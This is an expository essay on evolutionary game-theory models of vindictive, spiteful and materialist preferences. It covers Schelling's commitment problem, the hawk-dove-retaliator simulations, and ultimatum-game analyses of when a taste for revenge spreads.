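# When visible vengefulness pays: evolutionary models of vindictive and self-interested preferences

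## How evolution can act on preferences rather than behaviour

Evolutionary game theory studies how traits spread through a population when each trait's success depends on which other traits are present. In the founding models of the 1970s, the trait is a behaviour, such as fighting over food or backing down. Since the late 1980s, some economists have applied the same method to what people want. They assume that individuals inherit desires, act on them as sensibly as they can, and prosper or suffer as a result. They then work out which desires become common in the long run.

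Revenge is a hard case for this method. The avenger usually loses time, money or safety and recovers nothing, so someone who cares only about their own gain would never take revenge. To ask whether people who want revenge end up better off than purely self-interested people, we have to distinguish material payoff from subjective utility. *Material payoff*, which biologists call fitness, is what an individual actually gains or loses, and it determines how fast that individual's type spreads. *Subjective utility* is what the individual tries to maximise. The two are the same for a *materialist* but differ for a *vindictive* individual, who wants to harm whoever has wronged them even at a material loss.

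### Why a materialist's threats fail

Suppose a thief can take goods worth 4 from a farmer. The farmer could then burn down the thief's barn, but the thief would lose 6 and the farmer would lose another 2 in trouble and risk. A thief who expected this would not steal, because he would end up 2 worse off. The farmer would therefore want to threaten to burn the barn.

After a theft, the farmer has lost 4, and burning the thief's barn would raise his loss to 6. A materialist farmer therefore leaves the barn alone. The thief can work this out in advance, so he ignores the threat and steals, even though the punishment would have been large enough to deter him.

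The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Some threats only convey information, as when a person who says he will fight back if attacked is reporting what he would want to do anyway. The interesting threats are those that the threatener has "no incentive to carry out either before the event or after". He does have an incentive to bind himself beforehand, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. He might stake his reputation on the threat, sign a contract with a third party, or delegate the job to an agent whose salary depends on going through with it. Or he might pretend to want revenge so badly that he doesn't care about harm to himself, an option that Schelling thought "most readily available to the truly revengeful".

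Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, modelled a threatener who demands money but cannot commit to anything. He cannot extract a payment if carrying out the threat would leave him worse off.

If the farmer has a taste for revenge, he might value each unit of harm to someone who has stolen from him at half a unit. After a theft, burning the thief's barn leaves him at −4 − 2 + 3 = −3 in subjective terms, against −4 if he does nothing, so he burns it. A would-be thief who knows this about him stays at home. The farmer's changed preferences deter the theft without a contract or an agent.

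Jack Hirshleifer, another economist, developed this idea in a 1987 essay, *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*. He argued that emotion can make people carry out threats and promises that they would abandon if they only calculated their interests. Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, trace the idea from Schelling through Hirshleifer to Robert Frank, who argued that natural selection shaped passions such as rage to serve as internal commitment devices. A materialist may also carry out a costly threat to protect a reputation, and Del Corral (2015), in *Why do people keep their promises?*, treats emotion and reputation as separate sources of credibility. More recently, *Credible Threats* (2025) models how spoken threats interact with beliefs and emotions, and finds large effects in settings where standard analysis predicts none.

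However, the −3 that the farmer feels after burning the barn includes 3 units of satisfaction, which is not a material gain, so his material payoff is −6. Hirshleifer (1993), in *The Affections and the Passions*, argued that an emotion can survive in competition with rational self-interest only if the emotional party gains materially.

### Two levels: what people want and what they get

The *indirect evolutionary approach*, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992, keeps these accounts separate. Alger and Weibull (2018) set out its general form in their survey of the field, *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*.

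Each individual inherits a *preference type*, defined by a utility function. The model then works at two levels. At the first, individuals meet at random in pairs or small groups and play a game with material payoffs. Each player tries to maximise their own subjective utility, and modellers assume that play reaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could increase that utility by changing strategy alone. At the second level, only material payoffs matter. Types that have earned more than average across all their encounters become more common, and the process repeats with the new mix of types.

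*Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022) illustrates the first level with two people fishing the same lake. If one puts in effort *x* and the other *y*, the first earns a material payoff of (10 − *y*/2)*x* − *x*². The more the neighbour fishes, the less each unit of effort brings in. Two materialists will each put in an effort of 4. Suppose one of them is replaced by a person whose subjective utility is their own payoff minus half the neighbour's. That person fishes harder, at about 4.52, partly to leave less for the other. The materialist cuts back to about 3.87, because the neighbour's extra fishing lowers the return on effort.

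The materialist has the same inherited preferences in both matches but behaves differently in each. This is the main difference from the older models, in which selection acts directly on strategies and each individual plays the one it is programmed with. The program can include conditions ("back down unless the other side attacks"), but no individual thinks about what its opponent is likely to want and adjusts. Alger objects that a human life contains a huge number of different interactions, so evolution would have had to produce a ready-made response to each, and that people do seem to understand their situation and choose.

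The choice of approach also affects what evolution could produce. When selection acts on strategies, a strategy can last only if it is a best reply to itself in material terms. Alger and Weibull note that a population playing such a strategy looks from the outside just like a population of materialists. Inherited preferences aren't restricted in the same way, because a preference can change how other people behave if they have some idea it is there.

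This approach depends heavily on two assumptions, one of which is about speed. The usual justification for assuming an equilibrium at the first level is that people adjust their behaviour much faster than a population changes its preferences, so they have settled into sensible play by the time selection has much effect. This seems reasonable for a game that people play every week, but less so for one that comes up once in a lifetime.

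The other assumption is about what "evolution" means. It need not involve genes, since children also pick up their parents' attitudes and young people copy whichever neighbours seem to be thriving. When a type spreads through upbringing or imitation, its success is the number of what Alger calls cultural offspring. The mathematics is the same in both cases, because economists rarely model reproduction explicitly and use material payoff instead. That is probably a decent approximation for genes in a poor society. For imitation, it works only if people copy the materially successful rather than the admired or the loud, and nothing in the theory guarantees that they do.

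### Stability and drift

Theorists test whether a type can last with a thought experiment that goes back to the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price in 1973. A small group of mutants, all of one type, enters a population of residents, all of another. The resident type is *evolutionarily stable* if, whatever the mutants' type, residents earn a higher average material payoff than mutants when there are few enough mutants.

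For strategies and pairwise encounters the condition, which Alger sets out, is short. Say that a resident earns *a* against another resident and *b* against a mutant, that a mutant earns *c* against a resident and *d* against another mutant, and that ε is the share of mutants. The resident strategy is stable against the mutant one if, for every small enough ε,

(1 − ε)·*a* + ε·*b* > (1 − ε)·*c* + ε·*d*.

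The left side is what residents earn on average, and the right side is what mutants earn on average. Since ε is tiny, the first term on each side normally determines which side is larger. How each type fares against mutants matters only when those first terms are equal.

In a game called the stag hunt, a hunter who goes after hare earns 1 whatever the partner does. A hunter who goes after stag earns 3 if the partner does the same, and 0 otherwise. In a population of stag hunters with 5% hare hunters, the stag hunters average 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 and the hare hunters earn 1, so stag hunting is stable. Hare hunting is also stable, even though everyone would be better off if they all switched to stag. In a population of hare hunters with 5% stag hunters, the hare hunters earn 1 and the stag hunters average 0.05 × 3 = 0.15. Stag hunters would have to arrive as more than a third of the population to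 earn more than hare hunters, and the definition of stability only considers small groups of newcomers.

Suppose there are two sorts of stag hunter. The loyal sort always hunts stag, while the other sort switches to hare on seeing a partner slip away. As long as everybody hunts stag, no partner slips away and both sorts earn 3 in every match. Neither sort is stable against the other, and selection favours neither. In any finite population their shares will still change through *neutral drift*, because some families happen to have more children or more imitators than others. This drift can matter a great deal if hare hunters later start to trickle in. The loyal hunters earn 0 against them and the others earn 1, so what happens next depends on the shares that drift has produced by then. A taste for revenge can drift in the same way as long as nobody provokes it.

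The thought experiment is the same for preferences, with utility functions in place of strategies, except that a given mix of types may have several equilibria. Under Alger and Weibull's strict definition, a stable type must earn more than the mutants in every equilibrium. A type is unstable if some mutant type does better in even one equilibrium, however rare the mutants are. Quite a few types are neither stable nor unstable.

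### Vindictive, spiteful and reciprocating

In everyday speech "spiteful" and "vengeful" are near enough synonyms. In these models the difference between them is large.

A farmer who burns the barn of a man who robbed him, but leaves his honest neighbours alone, is *vindictive*, because his ill will is a response to a wrong. A fisher who overfishes a lake so that a neighbour will catch less is *spiteful*, because the neighbour has done nothing to deserve it and could do nothing to avoid it. Hirshleifer called fixed goodwill or ill will towards particular people an affection, and a response to a friendly or unfriendly act a passion. In his terms, spite is an affection and vengefulness is a passion.

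Punishment deters only if good behaviour avoids it, so a spiteful farmer, unlike a vindictive one, does not deter theft. He too values each unit of harm at half a unit, but he feels this way about everybody, whether or not they have wronged him. Burning the barn costs him 2 and is worth 3 to him, so he will do it even if nobody has stolen anything. Since the thief loses 6 either way, stealing leaves him 4 better off than not stealing, just as it would if the farmer were a materialist.

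A *reciprocator* feels goodwill or ill will towards other people depending on what they have done or what they are like. An example is an innkeeper who gives her best room at cost to guests known to be generous and overcharges known misers. Her hostility is conditional, like the vindictive farmer's. But she will also make sacrifices to help people, which he won't, and she may act on a guest's character even if the guest has done her no wrong.

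### What the other side knows, and when

A vindictive preference can deter only someone who learns of it before acting. The vindictive farmer kept his goods because the thief knew he was vindictive. If the thief had not known, he would have stolen the goods, the farmer would have burned the barn, and the farmer would have ended with a material payoff of −6, where a materialist would have ended with −4. The thief would then know that the farmer was vindictive, but this would help the farmer only if word reached the next thief. Schelling insisted that for threats in general, the other party must learn of both the threat and the commitment behind it before he acts. A person who can make himself unreachable until he has acted may therefore escape the threat.

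So a great deal depends on *observability*, meaning how accurately and how often a player knows the other's type before acting. Alger and Weibull concentrate on the two extremes. One is complete information, where everyone in an encounter knows everyone else's type, so the thief can avoid the vindictive farmer and rob the materialist next door.

At the other extreme, each person's type is private, and the thief knows only the mix in the population. If a share *q* of farmers is vindictive, his expected payoff from a theft is 4 − 6*q*, so he steals whenever *q* is below two thirds. A farmer's own type doesn't affect whether the thief steals from him.

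In most of life, people see one another's types with some error. Suppose that four in five vindictive farmers have a visible scowl, that one in five materialists does too, and that the population is half and half. A scowling farmer is then vindictive with probability 0.8, and robbing him yields 4 − 4.8 = −0.8 on average. Robbing a farmer without a scowl yields 4 − 1.2 = 2.8, so the thief robs only those farmers. They include one in five of the vindictive, who lose their goods and then lose more by taking revenge. The thief also spares the one materialist in five who scowls, although that farmer would not retaliate. Hirshleifer's 1993 paper has a setting of this kind, in which a player detects a selfish opponent only with some probability. The scowl in this example is innate, but if it could be learned, materialists would have an obvious reason to learn it.

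## The retaliator in contests between hawks and doves

In the oldest evolutionary model of retaliation, an animal hits back because it has inherited a rule for fighting. The animals have no preferences, and selection acts directly on the rules. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, built the model to explain restraint. Males of many snake species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks crash antlers but don't attack a rival that has turned its side to them. Biologists usually said that such restraint was good for the species, and Maynard Smith and Price asked whether it could also benefit the individual.

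### The 1973 simulation

Their simulated contest is a series of alternating moves. At each move an animal fights conventionally (by wrestling, say), fights dangerously (with fangs), or retreats and lets the other win. Each dangerous move has a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent, who then has to retreat. Maynard Smith and Price programmed five strategies:

- A *mouse* never fights dangerously, and retreats as soon as its opponent does.
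- A *hawk* always fights dangerously, until it suffers a serious injury or the opponent retreats.
- A *bully* attacks an opponent that fights conventionally. It turns conventional itself when the opponent attacks, and retreats from a second attack.
- A *retaliator* fights conventionally but answers every dangerous move with one of its own.
- A *prober-retaliator* does the same, except that on 5% of its peaceful moves it tries an unprovoked attack. It keeps attacking if the opponent doesn't hit back and returns to conventional fighting if the opponent does.

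An animal scores 60 for winning, −100 for a serious injury and −2 for each dangerous move that only scratches it. Animals that escape serious injury also get up to 20 points for the time and energy that a short contest saves. The computer ran 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen possible pairings. These are the average scores of the animal named on the left against each opponent:

| | Hawk | Mouse | Retaliator | Prober-retaliator | Bully |
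|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −19.5 | 80.0 | −18.1 | −18.9 | 74.6 |
| **Mouse** | 19.5 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 17.2 | 19.5 |
| **Retaliator** | −22.3 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 23.1 | 57.1 |
| **Prober-retaliator** | −20.1 | 56.7 | 26.9 | 21.9 | 59.4 |
| **Bully** | 4.9 | 80.0 | 11.9 | 11.2 | 41.5 |

A newcomer to a population of hawks nearly always meets a hawk, so the hawk column shows how each type would do there. Hawks average −19.5 against one another, while a mouse averages 19.5 by running away, so a population of hawks is not stable. In a population of retaliators, a hawk averages −18.1 and the retaliators average 29.0, so hawks die out.

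Maynard Smith and Price concluded that the retaliator was evolutionarily stable, and that a population would come to consist mainly of retaliators or prober-retaliators. They expected this result to survive moderate changes to the model's numbers, but large changes could overturn it. If a single dangerous move caused serious injury 90% of the time, striking first would give such an advantage that hawks would be stable. Hawks would also do best if retreating unhurt were as bad as being seriously injured, as it might be for an animal that fights only once in its life.

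In the retaliator column, however, a mouse averages 29.0, the same as a retaliator. Maynard Smith and Price noted the tie and called the retaliator stable anyway. But under a stricter definition later in the same paper, a resident strategy that ties with a newcomer must also outscore it in contests against the newcomer. The retaliator fails this test, because a retaliator and a mouse both average 29.0 against a mouse.

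### The game with three strategies

A smaller version of the game makes the problem easier to see. It has only hawks, retaliators and *doves*, who take the place of the mice. Two animals compete for a prize worth *V*, and the loser of a dangerous fight suffers an injury costing *C*. Two hawks each win half their fights, so each averages (*V* − *C*)/2. A hawk takes the whole prize from a dove, and two doves split it. A retaliator acts like a hawk against hawks and like a dove against everyone else. Kleshnina, Filar and colleagues (2017), in *Evolutionary games under incompetence*, give the payoffs in letters and for *V* = 2 and *C* = 4:

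| | against a hawk | against a dove | against a retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (*V* − *C*)/2 = −1 | *V* = 2 | (*V* − *C*)/2 = −1 |
| **Dove** | 0 | *V*/2 = 1 | *V*/2 = 1 |
| **Retaliator** | (*V* − *C*)/2 = −1 | *V*/2 = 1 | *V*/2 = 1 |

Suppose a share *h* of the population are hawks and the rest are retaliators. A hawk gets −1 from every opponent. A retaliator gets −1 from hawks and 1 from other retaliators, which averages 1 − 2*h*. This is more than −1 unless everyone is a hawk, so the share of hawks falls however many arrive. It also falls if the value of the prize, *V*, exceeds the loss from injury, *C*. Hawks would then completely replace a population of doves, but against retaliators they would still average only (*V* − *C*)/2, while retaliators get *V*/2 from one another.

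### How doves let hawks in

Without hawks, doves and retaliators behave identically and both earn 1, so their shares change only by neutral drift. If doves make up a share *d* of a population with no hawks, a newly arrived hawk earns 2 from each dove and −1 from each retaliator, an average of 3*d* − 1. The residents earn 1. The hawk therefore does better than they do once *d* is above two thirds. In letters, hawks can invade when

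*dV* + (1 − *d*)(*V* − *C*)/2 > *V*/2, which simplifies to *d* > *C*/(*V* + *C*).

A more serious injury raises the threshold. With *V* still at 2 and *C* at 18, hawks would need a population of more than 90% doves.

If hawks do invade, they can change the population permanently. With *V* = 2 and *C* = 4, Kleshnina and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. If the population starts with enough retaliators, hawks disappear and some mixture of doves and retaliators remains. Otherwise, it settles at half hawks and half doves. Hawks and doves then both average 0.5, while a rare retaliator averages 0, because it gets −1 from hawks and 1 from doves. Retaliators therefore can't return in small numbers, even though everyone earned twice as much before the hawks came.

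Even a failed hawk invasion increases the number of doves relative to retaliators. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, wrote equations for how a population changes when successful strategies reproduce faster. In the standard form, each type's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population average. A dove loses nothing to a hawk and a retaliator loses 1, so doves outgrow retaliators whenever hawks are present, even though the retaliators are the ones driving the hawks out. Nothing in the three-strategy game gives retaliators an offsetting advantage. If doves are rare, an invasion by 1% hawks raises the ratio of doves to retaliators by only about half a percent before the hawks die out. If doves are already at 60%, the hawks take much longer to disappear and the ratio rises by roughly 5%.

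A small advantage over doves would make retaliators strictly stable. Suppose doves give way to retaliators slightly more than half the time, so that when they meet, the dove gets 0.9 and the retaliator gets 1.1. A rare dove among retaliators then gets less than they do. Under the definition, any such advantage is enough, however small. If hawks keep arriving through mutation or migration, the advantage must also make up for what retaliators lose by fighting them. An advantage of 0.1 does so as long as hawks make up less than about 9% of the population.

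Prober-retaliators in the 1973 simulation do better than mice because their unprovoked attacks scare mice off. In a population of prober-retaliators, a mouse averages 17.2 and a prober-retaliator averages 21.9. But probing also starts fights with opponents who hit back, so plain retaliators average 23.1 in the same population and can replace the prober-retaliators. Maynard Smith and Price calculated that probing is advantageous only when mice make up more than 7% of the population. They added that a real population would always have some animals that acted like mice because they were young, old, sick or hurt.

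Mistakes can favour doves over retaliators. Kleshnina and colleagues gave each animal some chance of carrying out a strategy other than the one it had chosen (game theorists call a small chance of this kind a *tremble*). In their worked example, doves outcompete retaliators when retaliators carry out their own strategy more than half the time but not always, and the stable outcome is a mix of hawks and doves. If retaliators err more often than that, a population of hawks is stable. Doves have the advantage at low error rates because a retaliator gets into a fight when an opponent attacks by accident, while a dove retreats.

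### Corrections to the original result

The five-strategy result also soon drew criticism from J. S. Gale and L. J. Eaves, who questioned its numerical correctness in *Nature* in 1975, as Leimar and McNamara recount in their 2023 review, *Game theory in biology*.

The published scores themselves give reason to doubt the prediction of mostly retaliators or prober-retaliators. In a population of about 58% hawks and 42% bullies, both types average 20.4. A mouse there would average 19.5, a prober-retaliator 13.6 and a retaliator 11.4, so none of them can invade. A population that starts near this mix will stay there, and the prediction therefore depends on the starting point. Maynard Smith and Price had tested only whether populations of a single type could last.

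Schuster, Sigmund and colleagues (1981), in *Selfregulation of Behaviour in Animal Societies*, followed all five strategies over time, using simplified payoffs. They found that when the prize was worth more than the time wasted on a long contest, the population came to consist entirely of retaliators, but mice could then drift in. Once mice passed a critical share, hawks, bullies or prober-retaliators could invade, and the population might go through a full cycle before returning to retaliators. They credit the mathematician Christopher Zeeman with the detailed 1979 analysis of the case in which the prize is worth more than the wasted time but less than avoiding an injury.

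Retaliators can recover in this version because Schuster and colleagues assumed that they score exactly what hawks score against hawks and bullies. In the 1973 simulation they score less than hawks do against both, probably because they let the other side strike first. So whether retaliators can recover after a collapse depends on how much they lose by waiting to be provoked.

### Evidence from animals

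The animal evidence reviewed by Leimar and McNamara suggests that retaliation plays a smaller part than Maynard Smith and Price proposed. They argue that whether animals fight dangerously depends on how much future reproduction they would put at risk. Newly emerged honeybee queens fight to the death, since only one can inherit the colony. Some male fig wasps also fight dangerously over the females in their fig, and a comparison across species found that injuries were more severe where fewer females emerged in each fig. The threat of retaliation doesn't explain that pattern, because a wasp's opponent can hit back however many females there are.

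Animals also seem to use the safe part of a contest to find out who would win the dangerous part. In an experiment with males of the cichlid fish *Nannacara anomala*, researchers compared real contests with a model in which each fish gradually learns its relative strength. As the model predicted, displays that took little effort and revealed little came first, and more demanding, more revealing behaviour came later, in long contests between well-matched fish. An animal that has learned it would lose has a reason to leave even if its opponent has never retaliated.

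The evolution of weapons seems to fit this account too. In many animal groups, small but very dangerous weapons, such as short, sharp horns, have given way to large ones that rivals inspect or push against. However, these studies test retaliation only indirectly. A direct test would compare how attackers fare against opponents that hit back and against equally strong opponents that yield.

### Retaliation without deterrence

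Leimar and McNamara think that Cold War theories of deterrence such as Schelling's probably inspired the retaliator. George Price knew that literature well and had a contract for a book on the Cold War, which he never finished. But retaliation never deters hawks in his model, because they attack every opponent and the simulated animals remember nothing from earlier contests. It reduces the number of hawks only by leaving them with fewer offspring.

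The vindictive farmer in the earlier example benefited directly from his vindictiveness, since he kept his goods because the thief knew what he would do. But a retaliator that meets a hawk averages −22.3, where a mouse would have averaged 19.5 by running away. The benefit of retaliation comes later, when the population has fewer hawks, and mice share it equally.

Bullies are different because they do react, at least within a contest. A retaliator averages 57.1 points against a bully, while a mouse averages only 19.5. An animal that hits back therefore scores about 38 points more against an opponent that backs down, but about 42 points fewer against one that doesn't.

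Later models let animals learn about an opponent before fighting it. In *Eavesdropping and animal conflict*, Johnstone (2001) extended the hawk–dove game to include bystanders, who watch other animals' contests and adjust their own behaviour accordingly. He found that selection favours some eavesdropping if losing a dangerous fight is harmful enough. An animal's conduct in one fight can then affect how its next opponent treats it.

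Maynard Smith and Price had already considered what might happen if animals could judge an opponent in advance. Since the best reply to a hawk is to retreat, an animal would gain by avoiding reckless opponents, and others would then gain by faking uncontrollable rage. If too many did so, selection would favour animals that called the bluff. They suggested that an animal might therefore benefit from being "maniacal in an easily recognisable way that could not be counterfeited". They gave the male elephant in musth as a possible example. In this periodic state, he becomes aggressive and a dark fluid runs down his face from glands near the temples. Other elephants keep away from him, and he may hold a higher rank for some time after musth ends.

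## A vengeful responder in a bargaining game

In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the proposal. The money is divided as proposed if the responder accepts, and otherwise neither player gets anything. A materialist responder would accept even a tiny share, since the alternative is nothing, so a proposer expecting a materialist would offer only that. Rejecting such an offer is a simple form of revenge, because the responder gives up a little to make a greedy proposer lose a lot.

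Güth and Yaari founded the indirect evolutionary approach with a game of this kind in their 1992 chapter *An Evolutionary Approach to Explain Reciprocal Behavior in a Simple Strategic Game*. Noeske (2011), in *A Dynamic Model of Reciprocity with Asymmetric Equilibrium Payoffs*, explains that some responders in their game are inclined to reject unfair offers and others are opportunists, but nobody gets any satisfaction from making a fair offer. Güth and Yaari found that if players can observe one another's types, the responders who would reject unfair offers do better materially than the opportunists.

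Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, extended the argument to a game in which one player harms another and the victim can retaliate, but too late to prevent the damage. He showed that mutants with an incentive to retaliate can still be more successful than other players, and he considered both complete and incomplete information about who has that incentive.

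### When proposers can see types

Huck and Oechssler (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, reduced the ultimatum game to two possible offers for dividing a cake of size 2. The proposer can offer a fair split, which gives each player 1, or an unfair split, which gives the proposer 2 − ε and the responder ε, the smallest possible slice. In the examples below, ε is 0.1, so the unfair split is 1.9 to 0.1.

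A materialist accepts either offer. A vindictive responder gets extra subjective utility, more than ε but less than 1, from rejecting an unfair offer, and so rejects it. This utility adds nothing to material payoff. Vindictiveness doesn't affect how players behave as proposers, because vindictive players want fair treatment for themselves but don't mind treating others unfairly.

If proposers can see types, they offer 0.1 to a materialist and 1 to a vindictive responder, who then never has to reject an offer. In a large population, both types do equally well as proposers because they meet the same mix of responders. The vindictive type therefore earns 0.9 more per turn as responder, and it spreads whether it is rare or common.

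A population of vindictive players is also strictly stable, because everyone would offer a lone materialist 0.1 and offer the others 1. By contrast, doves could drift into a population of retaliators because the retaliators treated them exactly as they treated one another.

But the change does not raise the population's average payoff, because vindictiveness spreads only by getting vindictive players a larger share of a fixed total. Materialists playing among themselves get 1.9 as proposers and 0.1 as responders, an average of 1, and vindictive players among themselves also average 1.

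### When types are hidden

Huck and Oechssler doubted that people can usually recognise a vindictive responder, partly because every responder would gain by passing for one. They therefore assumed that a proposer knows how many people of each type there are, but not which type a particular responder is.

In a large population with a share *q* of vindictive responders, an unfair offer brings the proposer 1.9 from a materialist and nothing from a vindictive responder, an average of 1.9(1 − *q*). A fair offer always brings 1. The fair offer is therefore at least as good when *q* ≥ 0.9/1.9, or about 47%. For any size of unfair offer, the condition is

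*q* ≥ (1 − ε)/(2 − ε).

This threshold rises towards one half as ε shrinks. It is lower for less extreme splits, and would be a third of responders if the unfair offer were 0.5.

Below the threshold, every proposer makes the unfair offer. A materialist responder gets 0.1 and a vindictive one gets 0, so the vindictive type becomes rarer, and a small group of vindictive newcomers cannot establish itself. Above the threshold, every proposer makes the fair offer and every responder accepts it. Both types earn 1, so only neutral drift changes their shares.

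This drift is dangerous in the same way as the drift of doves among retaliators. A population can have 60% vindictive responders for generations, then fall to 46% by chance. Proposers will then switch to unfair offers, and selection will remove the remaining vindictive responders.

### Seeing types some of the time

In general, materialists do better in large populations when players' types are hidden. Oechssler qualifies this result in his lecture slides, *Indirect Evolutionary Approach* (2018). He credits Güth's 1995 paper with showing that the result can fail even if players observe preferences only sometimes.

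Suppose the proposer in the small ultimatum game recognises the responder's type in one encounter out of five and otherwise knows only the population mix. If vindictive responders are rare, an unrecognised responder always gets the unfair offer. A vindictive responder then earns 1 when recognised and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.2, while a materialist earns 0.1 every time. The vindictive type can therefore invade, as it could with any chance of recognition above 10%.

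Once the vindictive share has passed 47%, any chance of being recognised gives vindictive responders an advantage, because proposers still offer 0.1 to the materialists they recognise. This removes the drift. However, the 10% figure depends on how low the unfair offer is. If that offer were 0.5, proposers would have to recognise more than half of responders for vindictiveness to spread from small numbers. The example also assumes that proposers sometimes fail to recognise a responder's type but never misidentify it.

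It is also unclear why proposers would keep trying to read responders' types. In *Co-evolution of Preferences and Information in Simple Games of Trust*, Güth, Kliemt and Peleg (2000) let the ability to read types evolve alongside preferences. Their game is about trustworthiness rather than revenge. If the first player declines to trust the second, both earn *s*. If he trusts her and she rewards him, both earn *r*, which is larger. If he trusts her and she exploits him, she earns 1 and he earns nothing. Some players inherit a reliable way to detect trustworthy partners, which reduces their payoff by *C* per game. The rest have no information about their partner.

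When *s* = 0.4, *r* = 0.7 and *C* = 0.02, the conditions that Güth and colleagues derive imply that detection is worth its cost only while between about 13% and 90% of players are trustworthy. Above that range, cheats are too rare to be worth looking for. But once most players are trustworthy, they do better than cheats only if more than half the population can tell the two apart. The population therefore keeps circling, without settling at, a point where half the players can make this distinction and 90% are trustworthy.

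Proposers in the ultimatum game might face a similar problem. When nearly every responder is vindictive, a fair offer is nearly always the best choice, so proposers gain little by recognising the occasional materialist. If the ability to recognise materialists lowers fitness at all, proposers who lack it will spread, and materialists will again be safe from unfair offers.

### The advantage of rejection in a small group

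Huck and Oechssler found that vindictiveness can spread even with hidden types if the population is small. Each member of the group plays every other member twice, once as proposer and once as responder. As before, nobody knows which type they are facing, although everyone knows the numbers of each type. With ε = 0.1, the average material payoffs per game are:

| Materialists | Vindictive players | Who makes fair offers | Average for a materialist | Average for a vindictive player |
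|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | nobody | 0.894 | 0.950 |
| 7 | 3 | nobody | 0.683 | 0.739 |
| 5 | 5 | materialists only | 0.750 | 0.806 |
| 4 | 6 | everyone | 1 | 1 |
| 27 | 3 | nobody | 0.902 | 0.884 |

In a group of ten, a single vindictive player earns more than the materialists, so her type grows until there are enough vindictive players to make everyone offer fair splits. In a group of thirty, three vindictive players earn less than the materialists, and their type declines.

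In the group with seven materialists and three vindictive players, a vindictive player rejects nine offers of 0.1 and so loses 0.9. The proposer loses 1.9 with each rejection. A materialist meets three people who reject his unfair offers, while a vindictive player meets only two because she never proposes to herself, which saves her 1.9. She finishes 1 unit ahead of him over eighteen games, or about 0.056 per game.

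In the group of thirty she still saves only 1.9 in this way, but now she has to turn down 29 offers, at a cost of 2.9. She finishes 1 unit behind over 58 games. When everyone makes unfair offers, the general formula for the difference between the average payoffs of vindictive players and materialists in a group of *N* people is

(2 − ε*N*) / (2(*N* − 1)).

This is positive when *N* < 2/ε, which here means fewer than 20 people. The proposer loses 19 times as much from a rejection as the responder does, so rejecting puts the responder ahead as long as she has fewer than 19 people to reject.

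A vindictive responder would still be richer if she accepted unfair offers. If one of the three vindictive players in the group of ten were a materialist instead, that person would earn 0.789 rather than 0.739. But the other materialists would gain more, going from 0.683 to 0.789. Huck and Oechssler stress that punishing always lowers the punisher's own payoff, but that it can spread because evolution depends on relative payoffs. In this group, the threat of rejection does not deter anyone from making unfair offers, so the vindictive players get ahead only by reducing their competitors' payoffs more than their own.

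The effect of this behavior looks a lot like that of spite, but someone who rejected every offer would do badly once proposers became fair. Both players lose 1 when a fair split is rejected, so in any group of more than two people the rejecter would fall behind. The vindictive type avoids this loss because it stops rejecting offers once they are fair.

While the group has five materialists and five vindictive players, each materialist sees five vindictive players among the other nine people, or 56%, and makes fair offers. Each vindictive player sees only four, or 44%, and makes unfair offers despite insisting on fair treatment.

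If one of those five materialists were vindictive instead, everyone would make fair offers, and that person would earn 1 rather than 0.75. At this point, being vindictive gives an absolute advantage, not just a relative one.

*Haystack models*, in which a population divides into separate groups for a time, let biologists and economists study such effects on a larger scale. *The Evolution of Reciprocal Preferences in a Haystack Model* adds people who like to reward friendly behaviour. These rewarders can invade a self-interested population, and they help punishers, who then crowd out every other type.

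### Groups that grow and split

Most populations have more than twenty people, so Huck and Oechssler also considered a large population divided into groups. Its total size is fixed, and people play only with members of their own group. Someone who is alone in a group earns nothing. Huck and Oechssler make three assumptions about how the groups change:

- Types with higher material payoffs grow at least as fast as types with lower ones. They compare payoffs across the whole population, and change stops when everyone earns the same.
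- Occasionally a person switches type, group or both. Every such switch is possible, and its probability does not depend on the current state of the population.
- A group that reaches a maximum size splits into smaller groups, each with at least one member of each type where possible.

Their theorem concerns the long run as these random switches, or mutations, become extremely rare. If the maximum group size is below 2/ε, proposers make the fair offer almost all the time, whatever mix the population started with. If the maximum is 2/ε or more, two kinds of group can last: those in which everyone makes fair offers, and those of materialists who make and accept unfair offers.

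The proof is based on the number of mutations needed to move to fair offers and back. In a small group of materialists, one vindictive mutant is enough to start the change to fair offers, but going back takes at least two mutations. Suppose a group of ten has drifted down to six vindictive players, the minimum for everyone to be fair. If one of them becomes a materialist, the group is split five and five, and the vindictive players then earn more and recover their numbers. When mutations are very rare, the population therefore spends almost all its time with fair offers. This requires only about half of each group to be vindictive.

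Huck and Oechssler showed that the outcome reverses if people inherit fixed strategies instead of preferences. Suppose everyone makes fair offers and rejects unfair ones. People who make fair offers but accept anything can then drift in, since they never face an unfair offer. Once they are common enough, people who make unfair offers can invade, and eventually everyone makes unfair offers and accepts them. In a small group, a mutant who rejects unfair offers could still spread. But the others would keep making the unfair offers they inherited, so fair offers would return only if another mutant made them. In the indirect model, proposers switch to fair offers without a mutation once rejection becomes likely enough.

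One reason for caution about the theorem is that it doesn't specify how long the change would take. The three vindictive players in the group of ten average 0.739, more than the materialists in their group but less than the average of 1 in an all-materialist group. Since payoffs count across the whole population, a mixed group would tend to lose members to other groups at first. It could recover if it became small enough. In a pair with one player of each type, the vindictive player averages 1.45 and the materialist 0.55, because only the vindictive player receives a fair offer. But a group may take a long time to become that small.

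The limit of 2/ε is also less exact than it looks. In the proof, Huck and Oechssler state that in groups at least that large, vindictive players never earn more than materialists as long as anyone makes unfair offers. But by their formulas, in a group of 11 materialists and 10 vindictive players where only the materialists make fair offers, the vindictive players earn 0.798 and the materialists 0.775. Groups slightly above the limit may therefore keep their fair offers more easily than the theorem suggests.

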